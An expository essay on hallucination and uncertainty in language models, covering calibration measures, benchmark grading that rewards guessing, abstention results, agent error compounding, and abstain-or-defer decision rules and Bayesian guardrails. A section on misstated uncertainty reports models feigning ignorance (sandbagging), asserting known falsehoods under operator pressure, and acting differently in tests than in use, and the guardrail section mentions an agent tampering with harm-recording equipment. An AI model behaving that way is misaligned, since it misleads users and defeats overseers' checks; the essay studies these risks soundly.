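Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that anyone who measures hallucination should specify the reference world used to judge what is true. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is true of the real world. For a chatbot that answers factual questions, truth is usually the outcome that matters, so calibration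 here compares the model's confidence with the share of its answers that are true.

### Four measures of uncertainty

Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. As with the true replies about digits of π, that probability can be low simply because the model divides its probability among many wordings. Long answers also get lower probabilities than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. Kalai and colleagues report that models are often well calibrated after pretraining but may lose that calibration when developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

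Another approach is to ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how much they differ. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that a model knows the answer, because it can make the same mistake every time. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though there is only one. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members learn the same wrong probability.

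A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model generates this number as text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the spread of repeated answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2022 study found that sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts, but that tuning on human feedback could make their reports overconfident.

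Even a calibrated confidence level may be useless if it is the same for every question, like the clinic's overall disease rate. Researchers also measure how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. A model that always gives the same confidence scores 50%, which is no better than chance.

When a model declines to answer, it reports only that its confidence fell below some threshold, and users rarely know where that threshold is. A model can give few false answers because it recognises its mistakes well or because it declines many questions, so its error rate is informative only alongside its coverage, the share of questions it answers. Training on paired responses is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which none of these four measures does.

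### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to both stages of training. For pretraining, they relate the generation of true statements to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. They use the language model itself as the sorter, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. On an equal mix of valid statements and random errors,

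error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the sorter − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between how often training examples exceed the threshold and how often the model's outputs do. Ordinary pretraining tends to make this gap small. The other correction is small when there are many more possible wrong answers than right ones.

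Birthdays fit these conditions because no pattern predicts them and each person has 364 wrong dates. If the model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives all the dates equal probability, the sorter is wrong half the time. The bound is then close to 100%, which matches the fact that a date drawn at random is wrong 364 times out of 365. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They build on a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

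A system that replied "I don't know" to everything not stored in its database would fit human text badly, but it would not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, except in models that have only been pretrained. They attribute its persistence after post-training to how developers grade their models.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing earns 0.6 points on average. Under this grading, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing at 60% earns an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better.

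Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Optimising a model for such tests therefore encourages it to guess.

The paper's remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3. The table shows the expected points from answering; abstaining earns 0.

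| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (target 50%) | Penalty 3 (target 75%) | Penalty 9 (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that accurately judged its chances of being right would answer fewer questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose, and testers could check whether it did. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt these targets, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Letting a model search the web does not remove the incentive, because guessing still improves its expected score whenever the search fails.

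The argument about grading is mathematically simple and hard to dispute, but how much of the problem it explains is less certain. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new grading, so they have no estimate of how many false answers it would prevent. They also concede that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm an error causes, which varies with the application and the user.

### Questions with no answer

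*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain when a definite answer is impossible. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Some questions rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or leave out something essential. For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The team also made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting the background from ordinary problems and keeping only the final question.

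Another language model classified the replies, counting a caveat or a partial answer as abstention, as well as a plain "I don't know". Its verdicts were 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Results for the 20 models ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical ones. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average scores.

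Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, abstained less than the ordinary models they were made from. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such pairs and found that abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It fell even in mathematics and science, where this training is meant to help. Letting one of the reasoning models write more working raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

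The team could examine training stage by stage in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers had released intermediate versions. Training on example answers and on people's preferences between answers generally improved abstention, although not for questions with missing background. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models learn from this clear-cut reward to give definite answers. The result fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, but it does not isolate the effect of grading, because the stages also used different data.

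A prompt that described when to abstain fixed some of the failure, improving the scores of both ordinary and reasoning models without causing much needless abstention. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state a probability, which gives the user more information than a refusal. The reward must be highest when the stated probability is honest. The Brier score, which Lin and colleagues describe among the standard measures, has this property. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

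If a model with a 60% chance of being right states 100%, its expected penalty is 0.4 × 1² = 0.40. If it states 60%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and stating any higher or lower number increases it.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for a correct answer removes the incentive to do this. If the model states its true chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For the 60% answer, the expected reward is 0.36.

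Damani and colleagues (2025) pursue this aim in *Beyond Binary Rewards: Training LMs to Reason About Their Uncertainty*, which Kalai and colleagues cite among proposals for expressing degrees of uncertainty. This kind of reward requires questions with checkable answers, and the skill may not carry over to new subjects. Kirichenko and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can improve stated confidence, but also several studies in which it performed or generalised poorly.

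### How often current models decline

Tests of factual recall, such as AA-Omniscience from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, ask questions that have answers, which a model may or may not have learned. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%.

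In June 2026, *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) relayed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. All five models were near the frontier at the time, so general ability was a poor guide to whether a model would admit ignorance.

The range had widened by November. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for a new Google model on an updated version of the test, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Because the test changed, this rate can't be compared precisely with the June results. The figure comes from a small news site, but Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) also puts the model first. Its overall score was 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

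If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and both figures describe the same run, the model answered a little under 60% of the questions correctly and declined about 40%. Keeping false answers low meant answering far fewer questions.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. On 100 difficult questions without web search, the model was right on 60.1%, unsure on 12.9% and wrong on 27.0%. Anthropic subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right, which gives a net score of 33.1. If each error lost 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would score −20.9, lower than the 0 for declining every question. The model might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned such a penalty.

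Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without search. According to Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The extra answers must therefore have included at least as many wrong ones as right ones. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement.

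UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, that repeated published tests of 50 kinds of behaviour on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared in the newer models, which almost never cited nonexistent sources. The analysis has not been peer reviewed.

A model's judgements may be harder to improve when there is no answer key to check them against. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used the company's November 2026 model for biological research. The model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work.

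Most of these figures measure how often models answer, err and decline. They do not show whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated, which a user would need to know to rely on that confidence.

### When an answer takes many steps

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running programs and editing files. Its errors can come from gaps in what the model has learned, an unreliable tool, or a mistake several steps earlier. Agents that work together may agree because they share an error. Lin and colleagues surveyed 120 core papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and found that most methods were built for single questions and answers.

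Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong chance of success for the whole task, even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated at every step. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the same coin toss lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so multiplying gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, multiplying still gives 25%, but the task always fails.

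For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the correct figure is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of the steps. It equals 1 when both succeed on heads and −1 when they need opposite results.

For longer tasks, the overall success rate can vary widely even when the success rate of each step is known. If an agent must complete ten steps and succeeds at each 95% of the time, it completes the task about 60% of the time if the failures are independent, 95% if they all occur in the same runs, and 50% if no two occur in the same run. These figures assume that any failed step ruins the task, which is untrue of agents that can notice a mistake and try again.

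When early mistakes cause later ones, errors are positively correlated, and multiplying the confidence estimates for each step makes the agent look less reliable than it is. An estimate that is much too high must have another cause, such as overconfidence at the individual steps. Lin and colleagues say that direct measurements of this correlation in deployed agents are scarce. In their test on linked questions, they found a small positive correlation in one of four conditions.

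They also recorded agents built on four models over as many as 50 steps, and compared each agent's confidence during a run with whether the task succeeded. The stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used the step number. Averaging over steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. A developer who checked one overall calibration figure could therefore miss the problem in the longest tasks, where an agent has the most time to act on a mistake.

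A weak confidence signal makes more work for people. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one kind of case, an agent had to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence, and a review policy determined which cases went to a clinician.

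Working alone, systems based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability under the policy tested, the GPT-5.4 system needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the Sonnet 5 system 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits. Chatrath and colleagues argue that whether an agent is ready for use depends on both its accuracy and whether someone can pick out its wrong answers for review.

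### Reasons to misstate uncertainty

The reports discussed so far were wrong because the model lacked a good estimate or because training favoured definite answers. A sceptic could add that a capable model may have a good estimate and misstate it. It might claim confidence to win approval, or feign ignorance to avoid a task or hide an ability. If so, improving the model's internal estimates would not necessarily improve its reports.

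There is evidence that models can detect uncertainty that they do not report. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to decline it. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was in fact unsure about. The doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues saw in the written reasoning of reasoning models also support this, although the researchers caution that such reasoning may not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer.

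A model that has earned more reward for definite answers will tend to give them, whatever doubts appear in its working, and it need not intend to deceive. The user gets the same overconfident report whether or not it does.

Instructions can also lead a model to say things it has reason to think are false. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. When an operator tells it to assert a claim it knows is false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. A company deploying such a model could probably get it to sound more certain than it should.

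There is much less evidence for strategic misreporting. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), which would include feigned ignorance. This is evidence against frequent and obvious sandbagging, but monitors can catch only behaviour they recognise, and a false "I don't know" is hard to tell from a sincere answer.

Developers can detect overconfidence, whatever its cause, by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on questions whose answers they know. This check would fail if the model reported its confidence honestly in tests but not in use, so some test questions would have to be indistinguishable from ordinary requests.

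## When a report of poor fit changes the best decision

Even an accurate and honest report that a model fits a case poorly is useful only if it changes a decision for the better. It may not, because the best choice for that case may be the one the decision-maker would have made anyway. In the simplest kind of decision, the report never improves the choice.

### A single forced choice

In a simple example, an automated system must either carry out an action or stop. The loss is 15 for stopping and 100 for an action that causes harm. The model predicts a 10% risk of harm for every case. In half of the cases, called uniform, each case does have a 10% risk. In the other half, called split, nine in ten cases carry no risk and one in ten is certain to cause harm. The model can distinguish uniform cases from split ones, but it can't identify which split cases are dangerous. If it is second-order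 calibrated, it reports an epistemic variance of 0 for uniform cases and 0.09 for split ones.

Acting on a uniform case has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Acting on a split case has the same expected loss, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Stopping has a loss of 15, so the system should act in every case and can ignore the variance. If the loss from stopping were 8, the system should stop in every case, and the variance still wouldn't matter.

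The same holds for any choice of this kind. If p is the true probability of harm, each action has an expected loss of

p × (loss if harm occurs) + (1 − p) × (loss if it does not)

This is linear in p, so its average over the possible values of p equals its value at the average p. For a calibrated model, the average p is the prediction. The spread of true values around the prediction therefore doesn't affect which action is best.

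Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, make the general point that a decision-maker needs only the probability of each outcome, given the available information, to minimise expected loss. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, derives the same result for an agent that acts once and wants the best average outcome.

Kyburg (1987) raised this objection in *Higher Order Probabilities*. He considered a decision-maker who does not know which of several probability functions is correct and so assigns a probability to each. Averaging over them must give that person's ordinary probability, which is the one to use in decisions. Pearl went further soon afterwards, arguing in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* that the model behind a probability already contains the information about how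 accurate that probability is, so a separate distribution over probabilities is unnecessary.

Paired training fits Pearl's view fairly well, because the extra information appears as an ordinary prediction of how the first response changes the second. But information that needs no special notation can still be useful to someone who can act on it.

### Adding an expert

Now suppose the system has a third option. It can pay an expert 3 to reveal the true risk of a case, then take the cheaper action. In a uniform case, the expert confirms that the risk is 10%, and the system does what it would have done anyway, for a total cost of 3 + 10 = 13. In a split case, the expert reveals whether harm is certain. The system acts safely nine times in ten and stops the tenth time, at an average cost of 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.50.

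| Policy | Uniform case | Split case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always stop | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Always ask | 13 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| Ask only where epistemic variance is high | 10 | 4.50 | 7.25 |

Without the report, the best policy is to ask the expert about every case, for an expected loss of 8.75 per case. With it, the system can ask only about the split cases, which lowers the expected loss to 7.25. Hullman and colleagues define a signal's value as the amount by which it lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected loss, so the report is worth 1.50 per case. By that measure, it had no value before the expert was available.

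The report's value also depends on the expert's fee. If the expert were free, the system would ask about every case and the report would be worth nothing. As the fee rises to 4.25, the report's value rises to about 2.13 a case, because avoiding each unnecessary question saves more. Above 4.25, asking about nothing is better than asking about everything, and the report loses value as the fee rises further. At 8.50 it is again worth nothing, because asking costs as much as it saves even in split cases.

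The expert must also know something that the model doesn't. Suppose the expert never raises a false alarm but spots only some of the dangerous split cases. Each one spotted saves 85, the difference between the loss from harm and the loss from stopping. One split case in ten is dangerous, so an expert who spots fewer than about 35% of the dangerous ones isn't worth a fee of 3, even though the epistemic variance is as high as it can be for a 10% prediction.

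In this example the variance fully determines the value of asking the expert, because a variance of 0.09 around a 10% prediction is possible only if every true risk is either 0 or 1. At intermediate values, the variance is an imperfect guide. Suppose two groups of cases both have an average risk of 10% and an epistemic variance of 0.0016. In the first group, half the cases carry a 6% risk and half a 14% risk. The system should stop only when the risk is above 15%, so learning the true risk never changes its action. In the second group, 80% of the cases carry an 8% risk and 20% an 18% risk. Here the expert's answer leads the system to stop in a fifth of cases, saving 3 each time, or 0.60 per case on average. That is less than this expert's fee, but it would cover a check costing less than 0.60.

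Sometimes the person who receives the prediction is also the expert. A doctor may have spoken to the patient, while the model has seen only the scan. Hullman and colleagues point out that a calibrated probability can then mislead the doctor, because it is right on average for patients with similar scans but may be wrong given everything the doctor knows. In the split cases, a doctor who could recognise the danger but deferred to the 10% prediction would lose 10 per case instead of 1.50. A high epistemic variance would suggest that the doctor's own knowledge could improve on the prediction. A variance of 0 would suggest that it could not, at least if the doctor knows nothing more than the people who supplied the paired responses.

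### Two rules for abstaining

Under Chow's rule, the classic rule for abstaining, from a 1970 paper by C. Chow, a model abstains when the expected loss of its best available prediction is larger than a fixed penalty for abstaining. For example, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining, the model should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 80%. When the probabilities are correct and the penalty for abstaining is always the same, no other rule has a lower expected loss.

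Chow's rule cannot distinguish the split cases from the uniform ones, because the expected loss of acting is 10 in both. The rule abstains in every case if the loss from abstaining is less than 10, and never abstains if it is more.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a rule based instead on *regret*, which is the discrepancy described in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*:

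regret = expected loss of the model's choice − expected loss of the best choice for someone who knows the true process

In a uniform case, the model's choice and an informed decision-maker's choice would both lose 10, so the regret is 0. In a split case, the model's choice would lose 10 and an informed decision-maker's would lose 1.50, so the regret is 8.50. The rule abstains when the expected regret exceeds a set threshold. If that threshold is the expert's fee of 3, the system consults the expert on exactly the split cases.

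Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a number from data whose noise increases with the input. The loss is the squared error, and abstaining counts as a loss of 2. Even if the model had learned the true process perfectly, Chow's rule would abstain on about 87% of inputs, because the noise alone makes their expected loss greater than 2. The regret rule would never abstain with that perfect model. When the model has only ten training examples, the regret rule abstains on inputs for which those examples give too little guidance.

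In simulations of a similar problem, averaged over 3,000 trials, the regret rule gave the lowest regret at every training set size. With little data, most of the uncertainty was epistemic, so a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well. The setup favoured the regret rule, because Franc and Paplham scored all the rules by regret and gave the model the correct family of curves. They leave tests on real tasks to future work.

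The right rule depends on the fallback. The regret rule assumes that whoever takes over will do as well as someone who knows the true process, plus a fixed penalty for handing over. Chow's rule assumes that abstaining leads to the same total loss in every case, as when a car stops at the roadside. If stopping is the only fallback, the regret rule with a penalty of 3 would stop the car in every split case, for a loss of 15 each time instead of the 10 from acting.

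Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed that the two rules are the ends of a single family. They considered a system that should decide as many cases as possible while keeping both its average loss and its average regret within set limits. The best rule abstains when

(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty

exceeds a threshold, with λ between ½ and 1. Both kinds of uncertainty are measured here in units of expected loss. At λ = ½ the two count equally and the formula is Chow's rule. At λ = 1 only the epistemic part counts, which gives the regret rule. A value in between suits a fallback that avoids some of the loss due to chance but not all of it.

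The choice of rule matters less if the model errs mostly on cases that are also inherently uncertain. Paplhám and colleagues note that the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties can then be strongly correlated. When they are, both rules rank the cases in nearly the same order, and a separate report of misfit adds little to an ordinary probability. The worked example favours the separate report because its two halves have the same prediction but very different regrets.

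### Learning where the expert is better

*Learning to defer* does not assume that the expert knows the true process. As Ruggieri and Pugnana describe it, developers train a predictor together with a selector that sends each case either to the predictor or to a human. Training minimises the combined loss from the predictor's decisions and the human's. The human's loss can include a penalty for the time taken, even when the answer is right, and developers can limit the share of cases sent to the human.

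The selector scores each case by how likely the human is to do better than the predictor, and defers to the human if the score is above a threshold. A predictor trained to do well on every case may work poorly alongside the human, because it is partly fitted to cases that the human would handle better. The predictor can instead be trained together with the selector, so that it is fitted mainly to the cases it will keep.

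In the worked example, developers could send a random sample of cases to the expert and compare average costs. They would find that acting costs 10 in both kinds of case, while asking costs 13 in uniform cases and 4.50 in split cases. The selector would learn to defer only the split cases, and would reach the same 7.25 per case without estimating an epistemic variance. Learning to defer needs only one outcome per case, so it is a serious alternative to paired training wherever there are good records of an expert's decisions.

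Ruggieri and Pugnana note that records of the human's predictions typically cover only a small sample of cases, and that developers must treat the human as a fixed and possibly inconsistent black box. The combined loss is also hard to minimise directly, so researchers replace it with an easier approximation. The selector is specific to the expert in the records, and may send the wrong cases if that expert is replaced or overloaded. An estimate of epistemic variance depends on the model and the true process, so it remains usable when the expert changes, although someone still has to judge whether the new expert can help.

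### Tests, retraining and shared errors

A test can replace the expert. Suppose a test flags 80% of the dangerous split cases and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 17% of all split cases, and nearly half of those are dangerous, so the system should stop whenever the test flags a case. The expected loss per split case is 0.17 × 15 from stopping plus 0.02 × 100 from the harm that the test misses, a total of 4.55. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 5.45 per split case, not counting what it takes to run the test. In uniform cases it doesn't reduce the loss, because the 10% risk is already known and no test can add to that.

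The same reasoning applies to collecting more training data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* measures the benefit of new data by how much it should lower the expected loss of the best decision. Many researchers instead use BALD, a score that estimates how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. The paper argues that this score can be a very inaccurate estimate of how far predictive uncertainty would fall in the long run, because learning about parameters does not always improve the predictions that matter. BALD can still be useful for choosing which data to collect next.

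Choosing which inputs to label for retraining also requires a different score from resolving a single case. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best input to label is the one that most reduces the retrained model's error over all inputs, while regret describes only the input at hand. An unusual case that will never recur may therefore be worth an expert's attention but be a poor addition to the training set.

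The report can also be useful when many repeated decisions share one error. Suppose a system faces 1,000 cases, each with a predicted risk of 10%. If the risks are independent, acting on all of them will cause about 100 harms, almost certainly between 70 and 130. But if all 1,000 depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a new part is defective, there is a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of 1,000 harms. The average is 100 either way, so a decision-maker who must commit to all the cases at once and cares only about the average should still make the same choice in both situations.

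That changes if the decisions come one after another. With a shared fault, the system can act on one case and stop for the other 999 if the first ends in harm. The expected total loss is 0.1 × (100 + 999 × 15), or about 1,509, compared with 10,000 for acting on every case. With independent risks, the first case gives almost no information about the rest. A shared fault also matters if losses do not add up linearly, for instance if a company could survive 150 accidents but not 1,000.

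Epistemic variance does not show whether errors are shared. In the original example, each split case is dangerous independently of the others, so 1,000 of them would also cause about 100 harms, with little variation. To tell whether cases depend on the same fact, someone has to know how they arise.

### Guarding against the worst plausible case

People who make dangerous decisions often want protection against bad outcomes as well as a good average. Simeone describes a risk-averse agent that chooses the action with the best result it can guarantee with, say, 95% probability. The agent can use a *prediction set*, a list of outcomes that together have at least a 95% probability. It finds the worst outcome in the set for each action, then takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

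This kind of caution does not make the epistemic variance useful, because the agent still treats uniform and split cases alike. Harm has a 10% probability in both, so a 95% prediction set must include it, and the agent always stops. If an 80% guarantee is enough, the set can leave harm out, and the agent always acts.

The variance matters when the agent guards against wrong probabilities rather than unlucky outcomes. Simeone describes a rule that considers a set of plausible probability distributions and chooses the action whose worst expected result across them is best. Under this rule, the system acts in the uniform cases, where the only plausible risk is 10%, but stops in the split cases, where the risk may be 100%.

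Across 1,000 cases, this rule would prevent 50 harms by stopping 500 split cases, 450 of which were safe. The average cost would rise from 10 to 12.50. This increase is worth accepting only because the share of dangerous cases may be wrong. If conditions changed so that three in ten split cases were dangerous, acting on them would cost 30 each on average, while stopping would still cost 15.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail of this kind for AI agents. Before an agent acts, a separate system considers many theories of how the world works and how plausible each is given the data so far. It blocks the action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts a risk of harm above a set limit.

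One explanation of the idea uses a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. A vote would go wrong if the correct member were in the minority. If the committee instead adopts the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk. In reality, some theories are more credible than others, so the guardrail has to select which ones to keep.

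One version ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least α times the total plausibility of that theory and those ranked above it. Suppose a theory with 90% plausibility predicts that an action is safe, and a second theory with 10% plausibility predicts certain harm. If α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps both theories and blocks the action. If α is 0.2, it drops the second theory and allows the action. A guardrail that averaged the two theories would estimate a 10% risk of harm and allow the action under any risk limit above 10%.

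Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the plausibility the true theory had before any data arrived, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk among the remaining theories will be at least the true risk at every moment. This holds even when the data change over time or depend on the agent's own actions. Another version requires independent data from one unchanging source, and its guarantee begins only after an unspecified number of observations.

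Both guarantees require the true theory to be among those considered. If every theory treats the split cases as ordinary 10% risks, the highest predicted risk is also 10%, and the guardrail is no more cautious than a simple average. An ensemble is overconfident for the same reason when all its members share a mistake.

The team tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 equally plausible settings of the unknown rewards. A reward above a certain level made the game "explode", which counted as harm and ended play. The game represents a business whose pursuit of profit conflicts with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

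With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the guardrail blocked few actions. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over all the theories, and was sometimes worse on both reward and safety. Guaranteeing the bound with 95% probability in this game would require an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and at values that low the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

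The case for the cautious rule is stronger when data cannot show which theory is right. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when harm is recorded. While the recording equipment works, both theories fit the data equally well, so an average of their predictions depends on how plausible each theory seemed at the start. A guardrail that keeps both theories can block an agent's first attempt to tamper with the equipment, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

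Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among the open problems. Even with unlimited data, some simple theories that fit everything observed may predict harm from harmless actions, and there is no known limit on how much this would restrict an agent. The researchers suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. Other problems are that the calculations require a lot of computing power and that a neural network used to approximate them could make dangerous errors. An agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

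### Can anyone put a price on epistemic uncertainty?

Hullman and colleagues also question whether a model can learn its epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary training can reward honest probabilities by scoring them against outcomes, but scoring claims about how the true probabilities vary would require observing those probabilities. Hullman and colleagues cite proofs by Bengs and others that no loss function can ensure honest reports of epistemic uncertainty, and they conclude that ordinary loss minimisation cannot incorporate it.

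They warn against assuming that something has no value for decisions merely because one framework leaves it out. In their example, a decision-maker who could wait for more information would benefit from knowing how uncertain the estimated risk is. A doctor who is personally liable for each decision might also want to know this.

Paired responses answer the part of the criticism about learning. A pair is an outcome, so an ordinary loss function can score predictions of it. A model with calibrated predictions for pairs also gives the right epistemic variance.

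Repeated responses also make regret measurable. Paplhám and colleagues scored 14 methods of estimating uncertainty on images that many people had labelled, treating the spread of labels as the true process. They compared how well each method identified regret with how well it did on the usual substitute tasks, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing new training data. Some methods ranked at the top for one task and at the bottom for another. A method that detects unfamiliar inputs well could therefore be a poor guide to when to call an expert.

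The decision determines how much the report is worth. Hullman and colleagues' own framework allows an option to abstain and gather information for a fee. With that option added to the worked example, the report is worth 1.50 per case. Their objection to learning the variance still stands where each case has only one outcome, but a developer can test whether an uncertainty score is worth acting on. They can send a random half of the high-scoring cases to the expert, let the model decide the other half, and compare the average costs. Asking the expert would save 5.50 per case after the fee if the score picked out the split cases, but would lose 3 per case if it picked out uniform ones.

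## Preventing unsafe actions

In one experiment, Johnson and colleagues used a report of poor fit to keep an agent off dangerous ice. The agent has to reach a goal in a small simulated world and can take a shortcut across a frozen lake. In each episode, one randomly placed patch of the lake is unsafe. An 85-million-parameter model learned to imitate experts who always know where the patch is and avoid it, but the model could see the patch in only half the episodes.

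The experts cross wherever the ice is sound, so their crossings vary between episodes. A plain imitator that can't see the unsafe patch reproduces this variation by crossing at random, so it sometimes walks over the patch, which no expert does.

The training data can also mislead a model. Experts step only onto safe ice, so an expert's step is good evidence that the ice is safe. A model that guesses where to step, and then treats its own step like an expert's, will wrongly conclude that the ice is safe. Johnson and colleagues use the term "self-delusions" for this kind of confusion between cause and effect.

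Some invented numbers help explain how their confidence test avoids the danger. Suppose the lake has four crossings, and one is unsafe in each episode. An expert takes each of the three safe crossings 30% of the time and walks round the shore the other 10%. A model that can't see the unsafe patch gives each crossing a probability of ¾ × 30%, or 22.5%, and the shore path 10%. If it picks paths with these probabilities, it goes onto the ice 90% of the time, and a quarter of those crossings are unsafe.

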